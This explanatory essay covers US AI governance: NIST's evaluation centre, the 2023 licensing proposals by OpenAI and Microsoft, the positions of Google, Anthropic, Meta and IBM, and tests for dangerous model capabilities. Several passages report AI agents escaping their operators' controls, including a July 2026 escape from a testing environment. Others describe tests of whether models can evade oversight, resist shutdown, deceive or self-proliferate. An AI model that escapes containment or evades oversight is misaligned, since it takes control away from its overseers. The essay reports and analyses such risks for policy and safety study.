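Most of NIST's work on the most capable models now takes place in a separate centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST has since renamed it again, and its page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition, according to *'We are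 getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article about the order's effect on NASA.

The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models for abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The 2023 framework called for this kind of testing in general terms but did not describe it. The centre also examines foreign models, and in 2026 it assessed two from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It did not need their developers' cooperation because anyone can download the models' weights, but it does need cooperation from American companies to test models whose weights they have not released.

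Other parts of Anthropic's 2023 list have arrived piecemeal. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a testbed NIST launched in July 2026. It grades models in selected areas using data that developers have not seen, which stops them from training a model on the answers. The testbed resembles the one Anthropic wanted, but a performance grade would not necessarily reveal a dangerous ability. The same month, NIST published draft templates for documenting models and datasets consistently, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026). These come close to the disclosure standards in the memo. NIST also reports that CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI during federal procurement, a new form of Microsoft's idea of using the government's buying power.

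In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps that include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. These steps are more concrete than anything in the 2023 framework, and the second is a kind of stop rule, but they are voluntary.

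NIST's position has become less secure. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the centre's findings more influence over policy, but it would also weaken one of the original reasons for building on NIST, which was that companies and both parties already trusted it as a technical agency.

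## OpenAI's and Microsoft's proposals to license the most capable models

In May 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for a regulator with the power to stop developers, whom NIST could only advise. Both companies wanted the government to license the most capable models, and Microsoft also wanted it to license the data centres used for them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models.

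### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Sam Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Altman made his licensing proposal three times, in a different form each time.

Altman's written proposal is the mildest. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Companies would test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results, and a broad group of experts would keep the standards up to date. The "or" leaves open whether companies would need permission to release a model, since registration alone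 would not require it. Altman also did not ask for a new agency in the written testimony.

In his opening remarks, Altman (2023), in *Oversight of AI*, the transcript of the hearing, told the senators that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements, but he left out registration. Other people raised the idea of an agency later in the hearing, before Altman did. Marcus told Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI because the risks were so numerous and the field moved so fast. Senator Lindsey Graham then pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about an agency that could also take a licence away. Marcus agreed as well, while Montgomery preferred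 to rely on existing regulators.

The version that people remember was Altman's answer to Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed:

- a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", make licensees comply with safety standards and revoke the licences of those that did not;
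- safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by independent experts, who would say whether a model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman replied.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer to define them by their capabilities. When pressed for examples, he named the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. The second line would have been difficult to draw. Marcus had already told the senators about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views,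 so some existing models might already have crossed that line.

Altman did not intend the licence for existing models. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. The best-known licensing proposal of 2023 would therefore probably not have required a licence for GPT-4, the product that had brought him to the hearing.

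Marcus asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any widespread deployment. A developer could try a system on a million or even ten million people, but would need an outside review before offering it to a hundred million. He also wanted a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public money for research into trustworthy AI. He cited AutoGPT as a product that an outside agency should check for cybersecurity risks before release. Outsiders had built the program within weeks of OpenAI's releasing plug-ins for ChatGPT, and it gave a model access to the internet and the ability to write code. The example also supports his case for monitoring after release, since officials reviewing GPT-4 could not have examined a program that did not yet exist.

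The two triggers suit different dangers. Marcus worried mainly about false information and bad medical advice, which do more damage as more people receive them. A model that can help design a pathogen could do serious damage with only one user, so a trigger based on audience size would not help much, and Altman's capability threshold makes more sense.

The witnesses also discussed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Marcus had signed it, though he said he supported its spirit more than its exact terms and wanted to hold back mass deployment, not research. Altman objected to a fixed-length pause and wanted audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. This went further than his answer to Kennedy, in which he had proposed tests before deployment.

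Several senators doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley said that agencies usually ended up under the control of the companies they regulated, and proposed letting people sue AI developers instead. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that without money and scientific expertise the regulators would be no match for the companies' scientists. Altman and Marcus, the witnesses who most wanted a licensing agency, also saw risks in one. When Senator Peter Welch asked about them, Altman said an agency might slow American companies so much that China moved ahead, or impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus added that rules might look like action while doing little except keep small competitors out, which became the standard complaint against a licensing agency.

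### OpenAI's superintelligence post and its advice to the Commerce Department

Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international regulator in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which concerns future systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, require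 audits, and restrict how developers deployed and secured their systems. Companies could begin by adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put the rules into law.

OpenAI's founders wanted each country, not the international body they proposed, to decide what an AI may say. They also opposed requiring licences or audits for models below a significant capability threshold, and considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies.

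OpenAI's argument against trying to stop superintelligence is hard to reconcile with its suggestion of an annual limit on AI progress. OpenAI wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But an annual limit would also need worldwide monitoring, because one developer that ignored it could overtake all the others. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which are hard to hide at the scale involved. If that is enough to enforce a limit, it should go a long way towards enforcing a ban.

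On 12 June OpenAI responded to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) discusses both registration and licensing. Developers would register training runs that they expected to produce highly capable models, so that the government would know about the models in advance. They would need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe". Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security. OpenAI also suggested licensing the companies that supply computing power, to help with enforcement.

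The proposed threshold for needing a licence is clever because it would rise as more models were shown to be safe. The burden would fall mainly on companies developing models more capable than any before, and a smaller company catching up with last year's models might not need a licence. But someone would have to decide that a model had been shown to be safe, and OpenAI conceded that the methods for doing so were unfinished. It was still exploring and building tests for dangerous capabilities, and it described the choice of auditors and the standards they should apply as unsettled. Two of the three points that Altman had given Kennedy therefore depended on unfinished work.

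### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May, endorses Altman's call for licensing and proposes how to enforce it. Brad Smith, the company's president, wanted the law to place different duties on the companies responsible for each layer of the technology.

| Layer | What it is | Microsoft's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Products such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending software | Enforce existing law and give agencies more AI expertise |
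| Models | Highly capable foundation models such as GPT-4's successors | Licences from a new agency to develop and deploy them |
| Data centres | The buildings and chips on which developers train and run the models | Licences for operators, with continuing security and reporting duties |

The top layer needed little new law because existing law already covered the use of AI, as the four federal enforcement agencies had declared in April. Microsoft wanted new rules for the lower layers, where existing law covered little.

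To obtain a model licence, a developer would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test it. The process would include several checkpoints. The agency would control deployment according to the risk, and monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft thought a compute threshold was an imperfect way to decide which models needed a licence, since better algorithms would let developers do more with less computing power. It was willing to start with a compute threshold and replace it with a capability threshold soon afterwards.

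The data-centre licence was the blueprint's main addition to Altman's plan. An operator would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, safety engineering and possibly export-control compliance. A licensed operator could then help the agency catch developers who had not applied for a model licence, for instance by reporting any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. Officials would find data centres easier to monitor than software, which is easy to conceal. The Iowa supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI, for example, contained more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training.

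Microsoft based part of this scheme on banking's know-your-customer rules and called its version KY3C, for cloud, customer and content. The developer of a powerful model would have to know the cloud the model ran on, meaning it would use a licensed data centre. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with customers would have to know who they were. Labels would let the public recognise AI-generated content, such as synthetic video.

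Microsoft proposed separate rules for AI that controls electricity grids, water systems, emergency services or traffic. These systems would need "safety brakes", which Microsoft compared to the brakes in elevators. The government would first define which systems were high-risk. Developers would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down, and operators would have to test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, where the data-centre operator would have a second, separate way to intervene. An AI office assistant used by an electricity company would be exempt because it does not control the grid.

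Microsoft anticipated the worry that a sufficiently capable AI might work around its brakes. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight or resist being shut down. These results were reassuring about the models of 2023, but the worry was about later ones, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a closed testing environment. Microsoft treated the tests as a reason to keep evaluating new models and to license the most capable.

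Microsoft also stood to gain from the data-centre rule. Licensed developers would have had to build their own data centres or rent from one of the few companies, including Microsoft, that already ran facilities of the required kind. The blueprint allows developers to build their own and says that a licensed operator need not be a cloud provider of Microsoft's size, but very few companies could afford a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

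### Whether the government could enforce a licence

In a 10 June blog post, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation. Under licensing, only approved organisations could build the most advanced models, which would supposedly let the government contain dangerous ones. They argued that nobody could enforce this, and that trying would stifle competition and make AI riskier by concentrating it in a few companies. For example, if thousands of products depend on a handful of models, one security flaw can affect them all.

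OpenAI had supplied some evidence for the first claim, noting in its superintelligence post that the cost of building advanced AI falls every year and that the number of developers is growing rapidly. A licensing agency would therefore have more companies to watch each year, some of them abroad.

The proponents' answer was to control the hardware. Altman told the senators that the supply chain for advanced chips, and American power over the companies in it, gave the United States a realistic way to set standards that other countries would have to follow. Microsoft's proposal to license data centres rests on the same reasoning. This reasoning is persuasive for the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips in one place, but much less so once a model exists, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Microsoft admitted that moving a model's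 weights between countries was "currently trivial". A licence could therefore have delayed the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps by years, but not prevented it for good, and whether the delay was worthwhile would have depended on how the government used the time.

Critics say that licensing would stifle competition and that people would ignore it. Both can be true, because law-abiding start-ups would pay for lawyers and wait for approval while a foreign government or a criminal group ignored the agency. Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that a rule nobody obeyed could do little to stifle competition. They can add that even a rule some people broke would reduce the number using unlicensed models, and that those who continued would already be breaking the law before they hurt anyone.

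### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

In September, the magazine Reason (2023) argued that regulation favours large companies, which can afford to deal with a bureaucracy, negotiate favourable terms and influence the requirements in ways that raise costs for newcomers. It expected a dedicated AI agency to make this worse, because AI has uses in almost every industry and the agency could interfere in nearly all of them.

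Altman replied that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a high threshold would spare start-ups, academic researchers and open-source projects. He also told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models anyway, because of the resources required. He saw some benefit in that, since the government would have fewer companies to watch.

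The high threshold answers the objection for most small companies, which build on other firms' models or train modest ones. It does not help a start-up that wants to compete directly with OpenAI, because that company would have to exceed it. If the cost of training keeps falling, as OpenAI predicted, newcomers will eventually be able to afford a frontier model, and the licence will then be a larger part of what stands in their way. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter Altman, told the subcommittee that Altman's fears about the technology were evidently genuine. But a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it, so Congress would have needed some expertise from outside the licensed companies to write the rules.

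Other critics thought the proposal covered too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing inadequate on its own, especially if it applies only above a certain scale of capabilities. A model below that threshold can still be used for fraud or discrimination. Altman accepted that smaller models could cause great harm and would have to comply with some rules, but his three-point plan included none for them.

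### Whether a licence suits the problem

Neel Guha and co-authors examined four common proposals in *AI Regulation*: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether each was technically possible, whether the government had the institutions to run it, and whether it addressed the harm its supporters had in mind. They first argued that AI proposals often suffer from "regulatory mismatch", where the rule does not fit the problem. Microsoft's blueprint partly avoids this by leaving mortgage discrimination to existing law and reserving licences for highly capable models. The senators were less careful. Graham moved from bullying on social media to nuclear-style licences within a few minutes, although licensing frontier models would not protect children from bullying.

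*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of the many agencies that already have authority over some uses of AI. It also points out that officials would have to turn a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a test, which involves value judgments and may not always be technically possible.

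Stanford HAI favours two of the lighter tools. One is adverse-event reporting, in which companies tell the government when something has gone wrong, as drug makers do with side effects. The other is third-party auditing under government supervision. Both would let officials learn about the risks and check companies' claims without hiring a large staff. This approach would keep the independent audits in Altman's plan but drop the licensing agency. It responds well to Blumenthal's worry about an agency with too few experts, and it suits harms that start small and become visible over time. But if the first accident were catastrophic, a report would arrive too late, and an audit would have prevented the accident only if someone could have acted on a bad result.

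*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) analyses "approval regulation", in which the government grants a licence only after a minimum set of experiments, as it does for drugs. The paper gives several reasons to think that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a particular molecule, but it is hard to say where one AI model ends and the next begins. The harms of AI are also so uncertain that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to them. A clinical trial can estimate how often a pill causes liver damage, but no comparable experiment existed for proving that an AI system's benefits outweighed its harms, as Marcus wanted developers to do.

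The Constitution would probably have been less of an obstacle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The government would have to design the agency's authority and decision-making procedures carefully to comply with administrative law. It would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before officials take such an interest away. This requirement would affect the power to revoke a licence, which both Graham and Altman regarded as essential. Congress could have solved these problems by passing a well-drafted statute.

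### OpenAI's later positions

Congress did not adopt the licensing proposal, and by May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about it. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get the government's permission before releasing AI. In 2023 he had named losing ground to China as the first danger of creating an agency, but he treated it then as a reason to design the agency carefully. By 2025 he saw it as a reason to reject prior approval altogether. He had proposed licences for models more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI was selling such models by 2025, so the threshold does not explain why he changed his mind.

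OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. It published the paper "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" in June, and on 9 September, seven weeks after revealing the attack on Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Mandatory rules don't have to involve licences, as the crash standards for American cars show, so OpenAI could support them without again proposing the agency that Altman had described to Kennedy. Its call in November for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence is closer to another of its 2023 ideas, the annual cap on progress proposed in its superintelligence post.

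## What Google, Anthropic, Meta and IBM asked for instead

Google, Anthropic, Meta and IBM did not join OpenAI and Microsoft in asking for a licensing agency, and they did not agree on an alternative. Much of the disagreement is on the public record because in April 2023 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for public comment on how the government could hold AI developers to account. Comments were due on 12 June, four weeks after Altman's Senate testimony. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) counted more than 1,440 of them, about 175 from organisations.

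### Google's hub and spokes

On 19 May, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced the company's general position in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). In the accompanying white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Google argued that calls for a halt were unlikely to work and that countries heeding them could fall behind. It wanted governments to make each existing regulator explain how its powers applied to AI, update its enforcement and report regularly on the expertise it lacked.

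Developers of high-risk systems would have to document the intended uses and known risks, have independent experts assess the risks, and disclose the results without revealing trade secrets. The experts could still work for the developer. Regulators could penalise a company that did not comply, after giving it a reasonable chance to fix the problem.

In its June comment, Google called this arrangement "hub-and-spoke" and contrasted it with a "Department of AI", according to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*. NIST or a similar agency would be the hub, advising each industry's regulators. For example, NIST could write a common method for testing whether software treats groups of people fairly. Bank regulators would apply it to lending software, and health regulators to software that helps doctors diagnose patients.

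This approach is attractive because a health regulator already understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and has legal powers over the people who make one. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* describes a related argument from free-market advocates, who thought a single agency would either spread itself too thin over every use of AI or write rules too general to suit any of them.

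Under Google's plan, industry regulators would enforce the rules, so the newspaper's main objection, that NIST could not enforce rules without new powers from Congress, matters less than it seems. A bigger problem is that some dangers don't belong to any one industry. Google defined a high-risk system by the application its maker intended, and no company intends its chatbot to help design a pathogen. The most capable model in the country could therefore have escaped rules that applied to a simple tenant-screening program. Goodman accepted the case for industry regulators but concluded that the government also needed a central body, new or existing, for risks that cut across industries, including those from foundation models.

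Google objected more firmly to a single department than to licences. OnMSFT, citing a Washington Post report, wrote that Walker considered licensing for large models worth exploring.

### IBM's precision regulation

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had made a similar case at the Senate hearing on 16 May. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", a phrase IBM had used since 2020. She meant that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. A system that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job would face strict rules, while a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few.

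Congress or regulators would first say clearly which uses were high-risk. Companies would then have to assess the effects of their systems in those uses, including by testing for bias, and attest that they had done so. People would also have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. She wanted existing regulators, not a new agency, to oversee this.

IBM's approach puts the duty on the company that knows most about the setting. An employer that buys a hiring program can find out whether it rejects too many older applicants, which the developer of the underlying model may have no way of checking. The approach also leaves researchers alone. But it relies on users to identify themselves and fill in the assessment, which somebody planning an attack with a chatbot won't do. IBM's plan therefore reasonably addressed the problems Montgomery talked about but did little about the dangers that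 Altman wanted a licence for.

### Anthropic's tests and advance registration

Anthropic wanted the rules to depend on what a model could do. In *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), its response to the Commerce Department, it proposed that the government fund research into tests for dangerous abilities and use the results to set a risk threshold. Every model would then have to go through the tests. A developer whose model stayed below the threshold could release it after showing that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who could review the model immediately.

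Anthropic wrote of determining the right safeguards "before allowing deployment", which implies that somebody could refuse, but it did not say who or call its proposal a licence. It preferred to base the tests at NIST, which could not have stopped a release.

One reason for the request for research money was that tests for language models take a long time to build. Anthropic gave the example of BBQ, a set of questions that reveals social bias in these models. Seven doctoral students and a professor spent six months building it, and a company that wanted to run it still had to write its own software. Tests for deception or for the ability to act without supervision would be harder to build.

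**Advance registration.** Before starting a very large training run, a developer would confidentially tell its home government about:

- the size and type of the model;
- the total computing power and the expected completion date;
- the safety plan and risk assessment;
- the procedures for monitoring the run and halting it;
- the staff responsible.

Anthropic suggested 10^26 floating-point operations as a plausible starting point for this duty. In the same comment, it warned that rules based mainly on computing power would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It wanted to use the number only until better tests existed, but gave no date or condition for replacing it. The filing's heading "Require pre-registration" became "Establish pre-registration" in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the summary on Anthropic's website. The second wording leaves room for a voluntary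 scheme.

Anthropic was firmer about outside red-teaming, which it wanted to make a legal condition of releasing an advanced model. Either NIST would do the testing or independent researchers would, through an online connection to the model. Anthropic wanted the government to build up a supply of testers first, since nearly all the skilled ones worked for AI companies.

Since November 2022 the Alignment Research Center had been testing whether Anthropic's model could copy itself and acquire resources, and the testers had depended heavily on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest and suggested that developers and auditors temporarily exchange employees. This would spread the skills needed for testing, but auditors who hoped to work for a developer later would also have a conflict of interest.

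Anthropic also argued that testers need more access than an ordinary customer gets. Since further training can bring out new abilities, testers must be able to train the model themselves. Giving them the weights would risk theft, so Anthropic was building a tool that would let the Alignment Research Center retrain the model without seeing the weights.

**Antitrust guidance.** American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies that agreed to delay a product might look like a cartel. Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of cooperation on safety were lawful. Google went further and asked for "safe harbors", which would legally protect companies that did safety research together.

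Anthropic opposed outright any requirement that developers explain how their models reach their outputs, because no company could yet do so. It wanted the government to fund research into the problem instead. It suggested more tentatively that the government might keep a register of advanced chips, inspect developers for compliance and track exports of the weights of models above some level of capability. Export tracking would have been awkward for Meta, which was about to release a model's weights publicly.

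### Meta's defence of open release

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the model that had leaked earlier that year, and let almost anyone download it and use it in commercial products. In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of the first release. They feared people would use the leaked model for fraud, malware and harassment.

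Zuckerberg argued publicly for Llama 2 that open release speeds up innovation, because many more developers can build on the model, and improves safety, because more people can find and fix faults. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the warnings about existential danger concerned models that did not yet exist.

The safety argument comes from ordinary open-source software, where it has a good record. When an outsider finds a flaw in a web browser, the developers publish a correction and most users install it. A language model differs because the user is often the person to worry about, and he can keep the old version or train the refusals out of it. Public scrutiny would help honest companies improve their copies but wouldn't make that user's copy any safer. Clegg's argument was the better one in 2023, since a model with no dangerous abilities is safe to publish however people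 alter it. But his argument gets weaker as models improve, and somebody has to test each new model to know whether it still holds.

The other companies' plans were also hard to apply to openly released models. Revoking a licence would not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Microsoft's proposal that developers and suppliers know their cloud and their customers depended on somebody controlling access to the model. Testing before release was the one major proposal that worked equally well for open and closed models.

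### The six companies compared

The table also includes OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans. "Not requested" means that a company did not make the proposal in the statements described here, not that it opposed the proposal.

| Company | Licensing | New agency | Required testing | Registration | Preferred regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for training runs expected to produce highly capable models | A new national agency |
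| Microsoft | Yes, for highly capable models and their data centres | Yes | Yes, by the developer and outside experts | Yes, before large training runs | A new agency for models and data centres, existing ones for uses |
| Google | Not requested, though Walker thought it worth exploring | No | Risk assessments for high-risk uses | Not requested | Existing industry regulators, advised by NIST |
| Anthropic | Not requested by name | Not requested | Yes, including outside red-teaming before release | Yes, from about 10^26 operations | None named; NIST for tests and standards |
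| Meta | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | None named |
| IBM | No | No | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Not requested | Existing regulators |

Goodman listed OpenAI among the commenters who thought voluntary testing commitments would be enough, but in another note cited it for considering compulsory risk assessments before deployment. OpenAI had made both points, which are consistent if the voluntary commitments were for the present and the legal duties were for more capable models later. Microsoft also wanted a second register, for high-risk AI systems already in use, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

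### Commercial motives

Several of these positions suited the companies that held them. OpenAI led the field and charged for access to models that nobody else could download. Microsoft rented out data centres of the kind it wanted the government to license. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving a model away, and doing so made it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. The Llama 2 licence also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users, which included Meta's largest competitors, to ask Meta's permission to use the model. Axios (2024) similarly reported that Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems were mostly closed, had driven much of Washington's conversation about AI, while Meta and Google promoted more open systems.

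Google does not fit this pattern well. It kept the model behind its chatbot, Bard, proprietary, and its business resembled Microsoft's more than Meta's. Google and Microsoft were both developing highly capable models and running enormous data centres that could probably have met a licensing standard, but only Microsoft wanted a new agency. Self-interest does little to explain Google's position, because it could explain the opposite position too. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and may have feared that licences would protect OpenAI's lead, but if it had asked for licences, critics would have said that it wanted to shut out start-ups.

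*Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) reported Google's stake in Anthropic in February, and four months later the two companies asked the government for different things. Anthropic, which was far smaller than Google, told the Commerce Department that supporting outside audits could take a great deal of a developer's resources, but it still asked for compulsory outside testing. A company that wanted only to lower its costs would not have asked for this, though Anthropic did have something to gain, since it had built its reputation on safety research and its staff knew more about such tests than most of their competitors did.

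IBM's plan would have placed most of the new duties on its own customers, such as banks and large employers, while a licence for frontier models would barely have affected IBM. But IBM had announced software for documenting and governing AI a week before Montgomery testified, and stricter rules on how AI is used would have helped to sell it.

Self-interest is easier to see where the companies agreed. According to Goodman, about 47 per cent of the individuals who wrote to the Commerce Department objected that developers were training AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Google wanted copyright law to allow "appropriate and fair use" of such work, but also wanted publishers and creators to control its reproduction. Anthropic argued that the aims behind existing copyright law did not apply to AI and called for a new framework. Both companies wanted trade secrets protected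 in any disclosure, and both wanted the law to consider the liability of everyone involved, including users. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, would have made developers strictly liable. Writers and victims of harm might have borne some of the cost of the companies' requests.

The Washington Examiner reported that Consumer Reports, which did not sell AI models, also preferred an existing regulator and suggested the FTC. That is some evidence that Google's case against a new department had merit apart from Google's interest in it.

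### Later positions

IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open development. In 2024 Meta asked for bipartisan federal legislation that would set common standards and draw on the White House's voluntary commitments, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework* (2024). Google had turned its attention to state laws by March 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) covered its advice to the Trump administration. The company wanted a national framework that would override those laws, as eWeek's *Google to White House* explains. That month the big AI companies all asked the administration to revise Biden's rule on chip exports, but Fortune (2025) found that they wanted different revisions. Anthropic has moved furthest, since in 2023 it asked only which forms of cooperation on safety were legal, and by September 2026 Amodei was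 proposing that companies agree to limit the rate of progress.

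## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

Altman, Microsoft and Anthropic had all proposed rules that relied on tests for dangerous abilities, but hardly any such tests existed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published that May, set out the most detailed plan for building and using them. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and also Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter in March. They wanted regulators to examine models themselves as well as particular uses of AI.

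### What the tests should look for

Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme risk" to mean damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. They excluded the harm a model causes by doing an important job badly, since ordinary accuracy tests can detect that.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers run two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, particularly whether it would use its abilities harmfully without being asked. Even a well-behaved model can be dangerous, because a criminal can misuse it. The paper's rule of thumb was therefore that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming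 that a user was malicious or that the model pursued goals of its own.

Tendencies are also harder to test than abilities. For example, a model's statement that it would not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

| Capability | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in software, and avoiding detection |
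| Deception | Telling believable lies and impersonating a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing people's beliefs, or getting them to act unethically |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain influence among many competing parties |
| Weapons acquisition | Obtaining weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many steps and adapting them to setbacks |
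| AI development | Building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Recognising whether it is in training, in a test or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its developer's systems, earning money and running copies of itself |

Paying customers want several of these abilities. A business assistant that could not plan ahead would not be much use, so a rule that banned any model with even one ability on the list would ban most good products. Shevlane and colleagues were more worried about combinations of abilities, and pointed out that a model might not need every ability in a combination, because a user or a hired worker could supply the missing one.

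### Decisions that would depend on the results

Before training a model, developers would examine earlier or smaller models for warning signs and try to predict how the planned model would turn out. They would then test the model at regular intervals during training. A worrying result would be a reason to delay or pause the run, find the cause, and either change the training method or train a weaker model. The paper also advises developers not to promise customers a release date and to have other work ready for chips that a delay or pause would leave idle.

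The results would help a developer decide whether the model was safe to release and with what safeguards. Regulators could set a minimum period for this testing so that a company could not rush to finish it in a few days. The developer would then release the model gradually, watch how people used it, and test it again after any significant update. The model might also need testing for use inside the company, since a model that helps write the developer's own software could insert flaws into it.

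How much security a model needed would also depend on what the testers found, because a model with dangerous abilities is worth stealing. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to guard against their own staff, outside attackers and the model itself. For example, two people would have to approve any change to the systems that ran the model.

According to the paper, a developer in a mature system of regulation might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run. That would amount to a development licence, though the paper does not use the term.

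### The tests of GPT-4 for autonomous replication

The best-known early example was the testing of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit whose results Microsoft had cited in its blueprint. OpenAI gave ARC access to several versions of the model before its release in March 2023, so that ARC could check whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI described the work in a safety report attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

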